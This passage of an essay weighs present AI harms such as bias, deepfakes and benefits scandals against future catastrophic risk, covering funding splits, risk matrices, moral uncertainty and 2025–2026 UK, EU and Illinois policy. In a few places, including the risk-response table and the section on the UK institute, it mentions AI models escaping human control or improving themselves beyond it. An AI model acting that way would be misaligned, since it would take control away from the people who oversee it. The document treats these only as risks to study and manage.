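The first premise faces a dilemma. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work independently and do nothing wrong, but whose combined results are dangerous. A defender can reply that their failure to coordinate is itself a human frailty. But by that standard, every harm from any technology is due to human frailty if traced back far enough, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

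To make it useful again, the defender has to name the frailties that matter, and premise 5 fails at this step. Engineers can only decide which precautions an unreleased model needs if someone has studied how such a model might escape. This is harder than saying, after the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI should have been more careful. Correcting the right failings may therefore require the research that the argument calls unnecessary.

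People may also be unable to correct their failings well enough. Every house fire needs oxygen, but nobody prevents fires by removing the oxygen from houses. Similarly, even if every AI catastrophe required recklessness, recklessness could be so hard to eliminate that other protection would still be worth having. Swoboda and colleagues add that with a superintelligence, humanity would probably get only one chance. They also note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt human judgment. They accept that reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks, but not that doing so makes other work unnecessary.

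### Missing numbers

Hardly anyone has estimated how likely present harms are to lead to catastrophe, which is a serious weakness in the claim that they do. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds and the probabilities to later research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within military AI.

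Kulveit and colleagues quote a rare numerical estimate from the researcher Andrew Critch. He believes there is a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity will gradually give up control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result, with the handover most likely to come between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal belief, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call the risk only "substantial".

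The missing numbers matter because they determine how much good the work does. In the earlier calculation, disinformation and mistrust raised the risk of permanent collapse from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. A campaign that undid a tenth of that damage would lower the risk by about 1 in 5,600, which is more than the 1 in 10,000 by which the research programme lowered the risk of extinction. But nobody knows how much mistrust raises the failure rate. If it raises the rate only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, the same campaign lowers the risk by 1 in 500,000, a fiftieth of the reduction from the research programme.

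Someone who puts future catastrophe first can't dismiss these pathways just because no one has quantified them, since the probability of an AI takeover is a guess too. But it is not enough to say that some pathway exists, because almost any harm has some minute chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that preventing an existential catastrophe is extremely valuable even if its probability is very low. Anyone who relies on this faces the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh much likelier concerns.

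### How far "existential" can stretch

If every present harm counts as an existential risk factor, then bad schools and unreliable trains do too, and the term no longer helps anyone set priorities. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, but she does not say how to tell which ones do.

Swoboda and colleagues would use "existential" mainly for extinction, because most people in the AI debate are discussing extinction. This makes the word clearer, but it excludes a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a future in which people are comfortable but powerless, both of which many people would consider terrible.

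*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful test for powerlessness, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. By this test, a country whose voters pay no attention to what its AI advisers decide, but could still dismiss those advisers, has not suffered an existential catastrophe. The test still involves a judgment about which kinds of influence matter, because someone who never wanted a say in economic policy may feel that they have lost nothing.

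### Which victims gain priority

Even if some of these pathways are real, they do not make all present harms equally urgent. Damage to institutions and shared information would gain the most priority, because a society needs both to deal with almost any emergency. The table gives a rough judgment of how much extra priority different problems would get.

| Present problem | Possible route to catastrophe | Extra priority |
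|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and fake news footage | People ignore warnings in a pandemic or a war scare | High |
| AI arms race between states | War, or careless development of AGI | High |
| AI replacing workers | Companies and governments stop needing people | High if the theory of disempowerment is right |
| Mass surveillance | A repressive regime that nobody can remove | Disputed |
| False fraud accusations by a benefits office | Citizens stop trusting the state | Some |
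| Biased refusal of a loan | No clear route | Little |
| Sexual deepfake of a private person | No clear route | Little |

Job losses become a much higher priority when their potential to lead to catastrophe is considered along with their immediate effects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI that replaces workers to people who cannot afford to survive. Much of the protection against this outcome involves managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met, which is familiar work for trade unions and welfare ministries.

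The risk from surveillance is less clear. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen rank it low, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that surveillance could take away people's last defence against a bad government, the threat of revolt.

The ranking has some strange results. A fake video of a president announcing a missile launch might hurt nobody if officials expose it within minutes, but it would rank above a fake sexual video that makes a schoolgirl afraid to leave her house. A benefits scandal that reaches the newspapers damages trust in the state more than one that officials hide, so it would rank higher, even though the victims of the hidden scandal may never get compensation.

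Many arguments for the present-first view imply that this is the wrong way to value victims. If Meredith Whittaker's complaint about injustice or Loi and colleagues' appeal to basic rights is sound, the Dutch parents had a claim to help because of what the state did to them, regardless of how their case affected public trust.

Supporters of the reply can accept this. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the contribution to existential risk as something "over and above" the harm that AI already does to society, so one can count both. But if the stakes of a catastrophe are as large as they say, the contribution to existential risk will usually be far larger than the present harm and will determine which problems take priority. A foundation that reasoned this way might move its money from legal aid for wrongly accused families to research on election propaganda. The families would lose their lawyers,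 even though the foundation could truthfully say that it was still working on present harms.

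## Dividing effort between the two

The foundation that moved its money from legal aid to research on election propaganda may have made a mistake even by its own standards. The first lawyer it paid took the strongest cases, and the tenth took nearly hopeless ones. The first researcher likewise chose the most useful question, which left less for the others to discover. By closing its legal aid office completely, the foundation gave up its most useful lawyer to hire its least useful researcher. So even where present harms and future risks compete for the same money, the much greater importance of one does not by itself justify giving it everything.

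### A worked split

As an illustration, suppose a funder has 100 units of money. It gives *x* units to preventing catastrophe and the rest to present harms, and the total good it does is

*a*√*x* + *b*√(100 − *x*).

The weights *a* and *b* express how much each cause matters to the funder. (If it reasons by expected value, they already include the probabilities.) The square roots mean that four times the money does only twice the good. The funder does best when the last unit does equal good in both places, since otherwise it could gain by moving a unit. The last unit does *a*/(2√*x*) of good in one cause and *b*/(2√(100 − *x*)) in the other, and setting these equal gives

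*x*/(100 − *x*) = (*a*/*b*)².

If preventing catastrophe has three times the weight of reducing present harms, the 9 to 1 ratio gives it 90 of the 100 units of effort and leaves 10 for present harms. The total good is then 31.6, compared with 30 if all the effort goes to preventing catastrophe and 28.3 if it is split equally. A funder with the opposite weights would give 90 units to present harms.

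The result depends on diminishing returns. If every unit did as much good as the one before, moving a unit to the weightier cause would always help, so that cause would get all 100. The table shows the split for different rates of diminishing returns.

| Good done by *x* units | Share of a cause with 3 times the weight | Share with 1,000 times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| *x* (no diminishing returns) | 100 | 100 |
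| √*x* | 90 | 99.9999 |
| *x* to the power 0.3 | 83 | 99.99 |
| ln(1 + *x*) | 75.5 | 100 |

Diminishing returns therefore justify giving some resources to the less important cause when the difference in importance is moderate, but hardly any when it is enormous. Someone who gives full weight to 10¹⁴ future lives may still put almost all their resources into preventing extinction.

The third row roughly matches a guess by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he estimated that in causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. He imagined ten causes, one five times as good as each of the others. Spreading the money equally does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best cause does 5 × 2 = 10. On the same assumptions, concentrating beats an equal spread once the best cause is more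 than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that his argument fails if one cause is better by orders of magnitude.

He made his guess when far fewer people worked on AI risk. Returns also do not always diminish from the start. For example, a laboratory for testing frontier models might need 60 units of funding before it can test anything. A funder who gave it 50 to keep the split balanced would get no testing for the money.

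The formula also assumes that one funder controls the whole budget. Suppose instead that others have already put 95 units into preventing catastrophe and 5 into reducing present harms. Even for a donor who gives catastrophe three times the weight, the next unit does about 45 per cent more good if spent on reducing present harms. If her gift is too small to change the returns, she should give all of it to that work. Karnofsky does not recommend diversification to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year.

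### Ordinary risk management

Companies and governments regularly deal with very different dangers at once without agreeing on anything as exact as *a* and *b*. Sætra and Danaher (2023) propose in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that people who argue about AI should borrow these institutions' methods.

The main tool is a risk matrix, a grid showing each danger's likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put human extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. They put biased systems at extremely high likelihood but lower impact, and the environmental effects of data centres at high likelihood and medium or low impact. They call the grid hypothetical and say a proper assessment might look very different.

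They also take two principles from the Institute of Risk Management. Proportionality means matching the effort spent on a risk to its size. Alignment here means considering all the risks together so that the responses fit one another, not giving machines the right goals. In their example, one executive of a chemical company worries about spills, and another worries that a business so dependent on carbon has no long-term future. A competent board would try to prevent spills this year while planning a different business.

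Risk managers then choose among four responses. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Response | Biased hiring program | Model that might escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | Keep using it and watch for complaints | Continue development and monitor the model |
| Treat | Correct the program and test it again | Strengthen the model's isolation |
| Transfer | Buy insurance against lawsuits | Make customers or insurers bear the losses |
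| Terminate | Stop using the program | Stop training the model |

Tolerating a risk differs from ignoring it because a company must assess the risk first. Sætra and Danaher say that a company could acknowledge the 2023 extinction statement and still tolerate the danger for now, while the pause letter asked companies to terminate an activity, at least temporarily. They call transferring a risk a nice option for corporations but not for society, because somebody still bears the loss. No insurer could pay out after human extinction. Tolerance raises a similar problem, because the harm from a biased program usually falls on the applicants it rejects rather than on the company that tolerates it.

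### Ratings from experts and voters

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to collect ratings for such a matrix through a survey. In October 2023, 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters rated 18 scenarios, including discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, war between the United States and China, and extinction. They rated how likely each was "in the next decade or two" and how large its impact would be.

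Experts and voters both thought the existential scenarios much less likely than the economic and ethical ones, but considerably more damaging. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should balance their efforts across all classes of risk, which they say would effectively nullify the debate between near-term and long-term priorities.

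That conclusion goes further than the ratings support. They show that people take both kinds of risk seriously, but someone could give the same ratings and favour a split of 50 to 50 or 90 to 10. The questions also covered only "advanced AI", defined as much more capable than current technology. Even the question on bias was about whether future systems would increase discrimination, so nobody rated the harm existing systems were already doing. The experts were the few who replied out of 8,000 the researchers emailed, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that especially worried or unworried people may have been more likely to reply.

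Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiments provide newer ratings, but their scale probably didn't go high enough for extinction. The 2023 survey's impact scale had a similar limit. It ran from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so a participant who had rated a financial meltdown as catastrophic could not rate extinction any higher.

### Whether extinction fits in the grid

The ceiling is a problem for risk matrices in general. Suppose a ministry scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Extinction gets 1 × 5 = 5, and biased hiring gets 5 × 2 = 10, so the ministry spends twice as much on hiring. But a disaster that kills 8 million people and one that kills 8 billion may both score 5 for impact, and a likelihood of 1 may cover both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. The ministry could use finer scales, but it would then be calculating expected values, which depend on disputed probabilities.

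Companies also mostly use these methods for losses they expect to survive. After a spill, the chemical company can pay for the damage and correct its estimate of how likely spills are, but nobody could do this after extinction. Sætra and Danaher concede that existential risks are "problematic" for traditional risk management, and they quote a textbook's description of such threats as extremely difficult to evaluate and perhaps impossible to control.

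Sætra and Danaher answer that all major organisations that analyse risk include some unlikely disasters anyway. In 2021, for example, the US National Intelligence Council listed runaway AI alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They think that estimating probabilities helps a society avoid both overlooking a real existential danger and wasting money on an imaginary one. This is a good reply to someone who wants to leave extinction off the list, but it gives the ministry no method for scoring that risk.

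Another objection is that choosing what to measure is already political. If a civil servant lists "AI bias" as one risk and gives separate entries to rogue AI, engineered viruses and AI-assisted war, catastrophe looks like three-quarters of the problem. If bias is split into hiring, lending and policing, catastrophe looks like half. The usual grid also leaves out whether a harm falls on people who are already badly off, and whether someone wronged them. Some critics also think that merely discussing a risk such as extinction makes the future imagined by those who raise it seem more legitimate.

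Sætra and Danaher accept much of this. They recommend separating the question of how large a risk is from the question of what political effects follow from discussing it as something measurable, because people tend to mix the two up. They think critics of extinction talk could still use the framework to argue that their opponents overestimate one risk and underestimate others. Their opponents could respond, and the two sides might agree to tolerate the risk of extinction for now, or find that regulators have enough time for both problems. Sætra and Danaher doubt that people such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who suspect the other side's motives or ideology, would fill in a grid with them.

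Their proposal is most useful for finding where people disagree. If two officials place extinction in different squares, they can see whether they disagree about its likelihood or its impact. But two officials who place every risk in the same square may still divide the budget differently, because one gives priority to the worst off and the other counts everyone equally.

### When the doubt is moral

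Someone who is unsure which of those officials is right might try to treat moral doubt like any other uncertainty, by multiplying the value that each moral view assigns to an option by her confidence in that view. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show with an example about charities that it rarely leads to a split. In an AI version, a donor is 60 per cent confident in a present-first view and 40 per cent confident in a future-first view. Each view rates a unit spent on its favourite cause at 5 and a unit spent on the other at 1. If *d* of her 100 units go to present harms, the expected value is

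0.6 × (5*d* + 100 − *d*) + 0.4 × (*d* + 5 × (100 − *d*)) = 260 + 0.8*d*.

If returns do not diminish, this is largest when *d* is 100, so a donor who is only 60 per cent sure gives everything to present harms. If preventing future catastrophe were worth 5,000 on the future-first view instead, it would get everything. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* therefore warns that the method seems to push people towards a fanatical longtermism.

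The calculation also assumes that a point of value on one view equals a point on the other. A 2018 Open Philanthropy update shows how much depends on such assumptions, using a comparison of humans with chickens. To adapt its example, suppose a donor gives equal credence to two views. On one, preventing a benefits scandal is worth ten times as much as a certain small reduction in extinction risk, and on the other, the reverse is true. To average the views, she fixes one of the two values at 1, but neither view gives her a reason to choose one over the other. If she fixes the value of preventing the scandal, the risk reduction is worth 0.1 or 10, which averages 5.05, so she should fund the risk reduction. If she fixes the value of the risk reduction, preventing the scandal averages 5.05, so she should fund that instead.

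Open Philanthropy adds that expected-value calculations beg the question against people who favour work on present harms because they distrust calculations based on speculation about the far future. Using such a calculation to judge their view assumes that the view is wrong.

### Shares for rival outlooks

Karnofsky's alternative is worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each of several plausible worldviews. A worldview combines moral values with debatable beliefs about facts and methods. *Worldview Diversification*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says that the organisation generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, although it has no precise formula. In the simplest version, a donor who is 60 per cent confident in the present-first view gives 60 per cent of the money to addressing present harms and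 40 per cent to preventing catastrophe.

One argument for dividing effort is fairness. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares it to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to split the winnings. If people with different values did not know which of them would become rich, they might agree that the rich one should fund everybody's most important causes. If returns diminish as fast as Karnofsky supposes, the rich one would give up at most half the good she could have done by her own standards, while the others would gain a great deal. In practice, a funder with experienced staff in both fields can also change direction quickly if it changes its mind, and work with visible results helps it test its judgment.

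A donor might also split her money just to be sure of having achieved something, but this is a worse reason. Karnofsky points out that a philanthropist who achieves nothing does not go bankrupt, as an unlucky investor might. The philosophy paper *On the desire to make a difference* argues that wanting to make a difference personally can conflict with wanting the world to be better, especially in people who dislike risk. Someone wrongly accused by a biased program needs help, and it does not matter to him whose donation pays for it.

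Dividing money by credence alone ignores how much is at stake, which is the opposite fault to that of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Open Philanthropy imagines having 80 per cent confidence in one worldview and 20 per cent in another, whose opportunities would be 1,000 times as good if it were correct. Dividing by credence would give the second worldview 20 per cent of the money, while maximising expected value would give it nearly all. In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to settle on a compromise between the two methods, and it liked the idea of making exceptions for outstanding opportunities. If a small grant could prevent another scandal like the Dutch one, even a funder focused mainly on the far future should probably make it.

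### Trades between outlooks

Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed shares can also leave both sides worse off than they need to be. Suppose a foundation gives each cause $50 million every year. In the first year, another $1 million would protect two families from false accusations or lower the risk of catastrophe by six in a billion. In the second year, it would protect six families or lower the risk by two in a billion. If the foundation moves $1 million from present harms to catastrophe in the first year and moves $1 million back in the second, it protects four more families and lowers the risk by a further four in a billion.

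One remedy is to let the two outlooks trade. Open Philanthropy had already considered deals such as giving the long-term budget more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing rises above some level, and the near-term budget more if it falls below another. Sempere objects that the terms of a trade may depend on which side bargains harder. He would rather estimate the relative value of the causes directly, but he admits such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative work on the far future.

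Kaczmarek and colleagues turn trading into a general theory. They treat each moral view as a person who owns a share of the money in proportion to the donor's credence in that view, and who can spend it alone or make a deal. Deals help when the two sides would otherwise cancel each other out. Suppose one view wants a campaign to make AI companies publish their model designs, and the other wants a campaign to keep them secret. Each view rates its own campaign at 10, its rival's at −10, and a campaign for independent audits at 3. If each side spends its half of the money on its own campaign, both end up with zero, but if they put everything into audits, both get 3.

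The theory chooses among possible deals with a rule from the mathematician John Nash. The winning deal is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains, each measured from what would happen without a deal. For the audits, the product is 3 × 3 = 9. If all the future-first view's ratings were multiplied by 1,000, every product would be 1,000 times larger and the same deal would win. This protects the donor from having to give everything to a view just because its claimed stakes are enormous. But the larger ratings would also make no difference if the stakes really were that large.

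Some decisions can't be divided the way money can. A parliament, for example, cannot both ban a model and allow it. In one version of the theory, a lottery decides, and a view with 10 per cent of the credence has a 10 per cent chance of winning. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible even when a life is at stake, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In a different version, the decision-maker takes the option that would be most likely to win the lottery.

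The result can also depend on whether people consider decisions separately or together. Suppose a minister has equal credence in the two views and must decide whether to ban a biased hiring program and whether to pause the training of a frontier model. The present-first view strongly favours the ban and slightly opposes the pause, while the future-first view strongly favours the pause and slightly opposes the ban. If the minister considers each decision separately, it is a toss-up, because neither side has anything to offer the other. Considering them together lets the two sides agree to both measures, so each gets what matters most to it. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore think that people should consider all the combinations of choices available to them at the time.

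## What each view would change in research, law and funding

A government that adopted one of the views discussed so far would have to decide what to research, which systems to regulate, what its public AI institute should do and whom to fund. The table gives likely answers. (The shared-remedies view favours work that helps with both problems, and the divided-effort view reserves something for each.)

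| View | Research agenda | What triggers regulation | Mandate of a public institute | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-first | Bias, deepfakes, chatbots' effects on users | The use of a system, such as hiring or deciding on benefits | Investigate complaints and test systems in use | Legal aid, investigative journalism, groups representing the people affected |
| Future-first | Alignment, control, dangerous capabilities | The capability of a model, even before its release | Test frontier models for dangers such as escape or help with weapons | Alignment research, defences against engineered viruses |
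| Shared-remedies | Interpretability, auditing methods, incident reporting | Either | Inspect any AI company, with specialists in both kinds of harm | Audit tools, cybersecurity |
| Divided-effort | Both agendas, with separate budgets | Both, under separate rules | Two institutes, or one with a protected budget for each concern | A share for each, which funders revise as the evidence changes |

Supporters of the present-first view have reason to favour regulating systems by their use, because the same software can be harmless in one office and harmful in another. A program that sorts letters by the sender's nationality might help a post room find a translator, but a tax office could use it to choose whom to investigate for fraud. Regulation by use also covers software like Robodebt's, which is too simple to reach any capability threshold. A present-first research budget would set aside money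 for subjects that other funders neglect. Loi and colleagues, for example, fear that emotional manipulation by chatbots gets too little study when much of the money for alignment research goes to existential risk.

Supporters of the future-first view want rules that apply during training, because it may be too late to act once customers are using a model, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so legislators usually rely on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. Computation is a rough measure of capability, and it becomes less accurate as engineers learn to build better models with less of it.

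The shared-remedies row follows from the audit example, where the same legal powers served two different tests. Loi and colleagues doubt that such cooperation would last. They accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but think this fails when one side treats extinction as categorically more important than any present harm. A joint institute's director who held that view would send inspectors to the frontier laboratories whenever the two kinds of work conflicted.

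Supporters of divided effort would protect the budgets for present harms and future catastrophe from being raided to fund each other. As in the worked split, the first few specialists usually do the most good, so a minister should hesitate to move the last bias investigator to the frontier team after a week of alarming news. But if the teams are separate, each may assume that the other is dealing with a problem such as AI propaganda.

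### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain gave the AI Safety Institute it founded in 2023 a mandate covering both present harms and future catastrophe. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme possibility that humanity would lose control of AI completely.

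On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

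Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in the written statement to Parliament *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described security as the priority that the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement. Perhaps the team had done little work on bias in practice, in which case the renaming ended a promise to do that work more than the work itself. Kyle added that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Some experts still worried that the government was turning from safety to national security, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

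The new mandate clearly gave bias lower priority, but it kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. It also kept the long-term concern. Kyle told Parliament that Britain could not ignore the possibility of danger from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute lists alignment and control among its research areas, along with cyber misuse and the resilience of society. The mandate separated security from fairness, and both categories include harms that are already happening.

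The dispute over priorities does not seem to have caused the change. Kyle's stated reasons were national security, crime and economic growth, and he thought growth was impossible unless Britain reduced the risks of AI. In a letter to the chair of a select committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025), he also said that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. An American administration hostile to campaigns against bias had taken office less than four weeks earlier, which may have mattered, but neither the press release nor the written statement mentions it.

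The British government gave much higher priority to the risk of losing control of AI in the autumn of 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to put human control of AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

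This time the future-first concern openly gained priority, mainly because of new evidence and recent incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the extra money announced for the institute in October to security incidents during tests of models by OpenAI and Anthropic. A cyberattack in late November also disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to many of Britain's poorest people. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. Someone who cares most about the worst off therefore has a reason to fund security too.

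### The European Union's two timetables

The European Union's AI Act imposes two sets of duties. The first depends on how a system is used and covers "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A company selling hiring software, for example, must check its data for bias and make human oversight possible. The second applies to general-purpose models however customers use them, and the makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole.

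The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields just listed and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) points out that the Omnibus did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, as planned.

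People worried about powerful models therefore gained a 16-month head start over people worried about hiring software. If hiring software wrongly rejects a woman in early 2027, she can still sue under older anti-discrimination laws, but she may find it harder to prove her case without the records the Act would have required the company to keep.

Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to the high-risk rules to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The general-purpose duties depended less on such standards and bodies, because a voluntary code of practice was ready in 2025 and a single AI Office in Brussels deals with a small number of large developers. The high-risk rules affect employers, banks and schools in 27 countries.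 Regulation by capability therefore went first largely because it was easier to organise. The delay also benefited businesses that disliked the burden of the high-risk rules, whatever their views on extinction risk.

The same law also helped people who investigate discrimination. To check whether a program treats ethnic groups equally, an auditor usually has to know who belongs to which group, but European privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already made an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends that exception to organisations that use those systems and to the makers and users of other AI, if the data is strictly necessary and they follow the same safeguards. Recital 9 gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

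Victims of sexual deepfakes gained much more. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and also other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Recital 12 still allows developers to build the underlying technical capability, so the ban depends on what a provider puts on the market and how well it guards against misuse.

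The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop "nudification" apps from spreading through their services. Companies must comply before the guidelines are final, since the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 8 January 2027. Sites hosted outside Europe may be hard to control.

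Recital 10 attributes this ban to the widespread use of such systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, gives a similar reason in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). He thought the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem, and he wanted to ban the technology instead of scolding the platforms. The EU adopted the law in July, two months before Jacob Coxon's resignation revived the public argument about extinction, so the ban can't be used to judge whether that alarm drew attention away from deepfakes. But it is an example of how one law can delay protection against one present harm while strengthening protection against another.

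### American state laws

Illinois regulates by capability through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the count includes later modifications such as fine-tuning, and many of the heavier duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in late 2025, are very similar. New York had overhauled its law by April 2026.

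Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and report on those risks before they release a new frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The plan must also cover risks from a company's internal use of its models. The law would not affect a small company whose simple software wrongly accuses families of benefit fraud.

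The number of models above the threshold will probably grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law written for the most advanced models of 2026 may therefore apply to many that seem ordinary by 2030. The revenue threshold will still exempt small developers from the heavier duties.

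Concern about future catastrophe did shape the Illinois law. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, said she wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*). The senate passed the bill 52 to 5. But a state acted at all because of a separate dispute over federal regulation. According to the Daily Herald, Governor Pritzker said that Congress and President Trump should have passed a similar law, and that many of them were captive to interests that profit from having no regulation. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that Trump had issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI.

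These laws weaken one reply to the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues could cite the California governor's veto of a bill on catastrophic risk when they considered whether politicians concentrate on future AI. Three states have since passed laws on the subject. But people in Illinois did not lose protection from biased hiring software as a result. A 2024 amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that discriminates against applicants. Illinois now has roughly the pair of laws that the divided-effort view recommends, although there is no sign that anyone planned the division.

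### Who gets the money

Britain's October 2026 budget allows a rough comparison of public spending. The amounts in the table come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade association techUK.

| Recipient | New money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing medicines against them |
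| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing frontier models and setting technical standards |
| National vulnerability centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in important computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Defending against cyberattacks |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Studying AI's economic effects |

The first four items come to £415 million, about 18 times as much as the Economics Institute receives, but this overstates the gap between spending on future catastrophe and spending on present harms. Hospitals and benefits offices already suffer cyberattacks. If the £130 million for the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield counts as money for present harms, the ratio falls to less than 2 to 1. Part of the biosecurity money also pays for medicines and surveillance that would help in a natural epidemic.

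Still, none of the items that techUK highlights in the package is for work on bias or discrimination. Regulators that enforce equality and privacy law spend some of their own budgets on AI cases, but a table of AI spending leaves that money out. Work on bias may therefore look less well funded than it is, because it is often part of ordinary law enforcement, while frontier testing has its own institute.

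The biosecurity laboratory will also get up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using AI models. That figure is mostly an estimate of what the companies would otherwise charge. The government called the credits a vote of confidence. Someone who distrusts the industry's influence may be uneasy that a public laboratory will depend on the companies whose products create some of the danger. The laboratory also can't use the credits to hire biologists.

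America's equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A government can therefore talk a lot about superintelligence while spending relatively little on testing for its dangers.

Private money is even harder to compare. In the best-known totals, both from 2023, Open Philanthropy had already given $336 million for AI safety, while the ten foundations planned to give $200 million or more for present harms. Neither total includes what AI companies spend on their own safety staff or content filters. Adding up more sources can also count the same money twice. Britain's Alignment Project, which Loi and colleagues cite as an example of long-term funding, combines money from governments, companies, investors and charities, so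 a charity's grant might appear in its own accounts and again in the project's total.

Even perfect totals would not show where the next million would do the most good.

### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model without the developer's permission. People who fear that a few rich companies will control AI may therefore want developers to publish the weights. A university in Nairobi could then adapt a model to local languages, and outside researchers could check it for bias.

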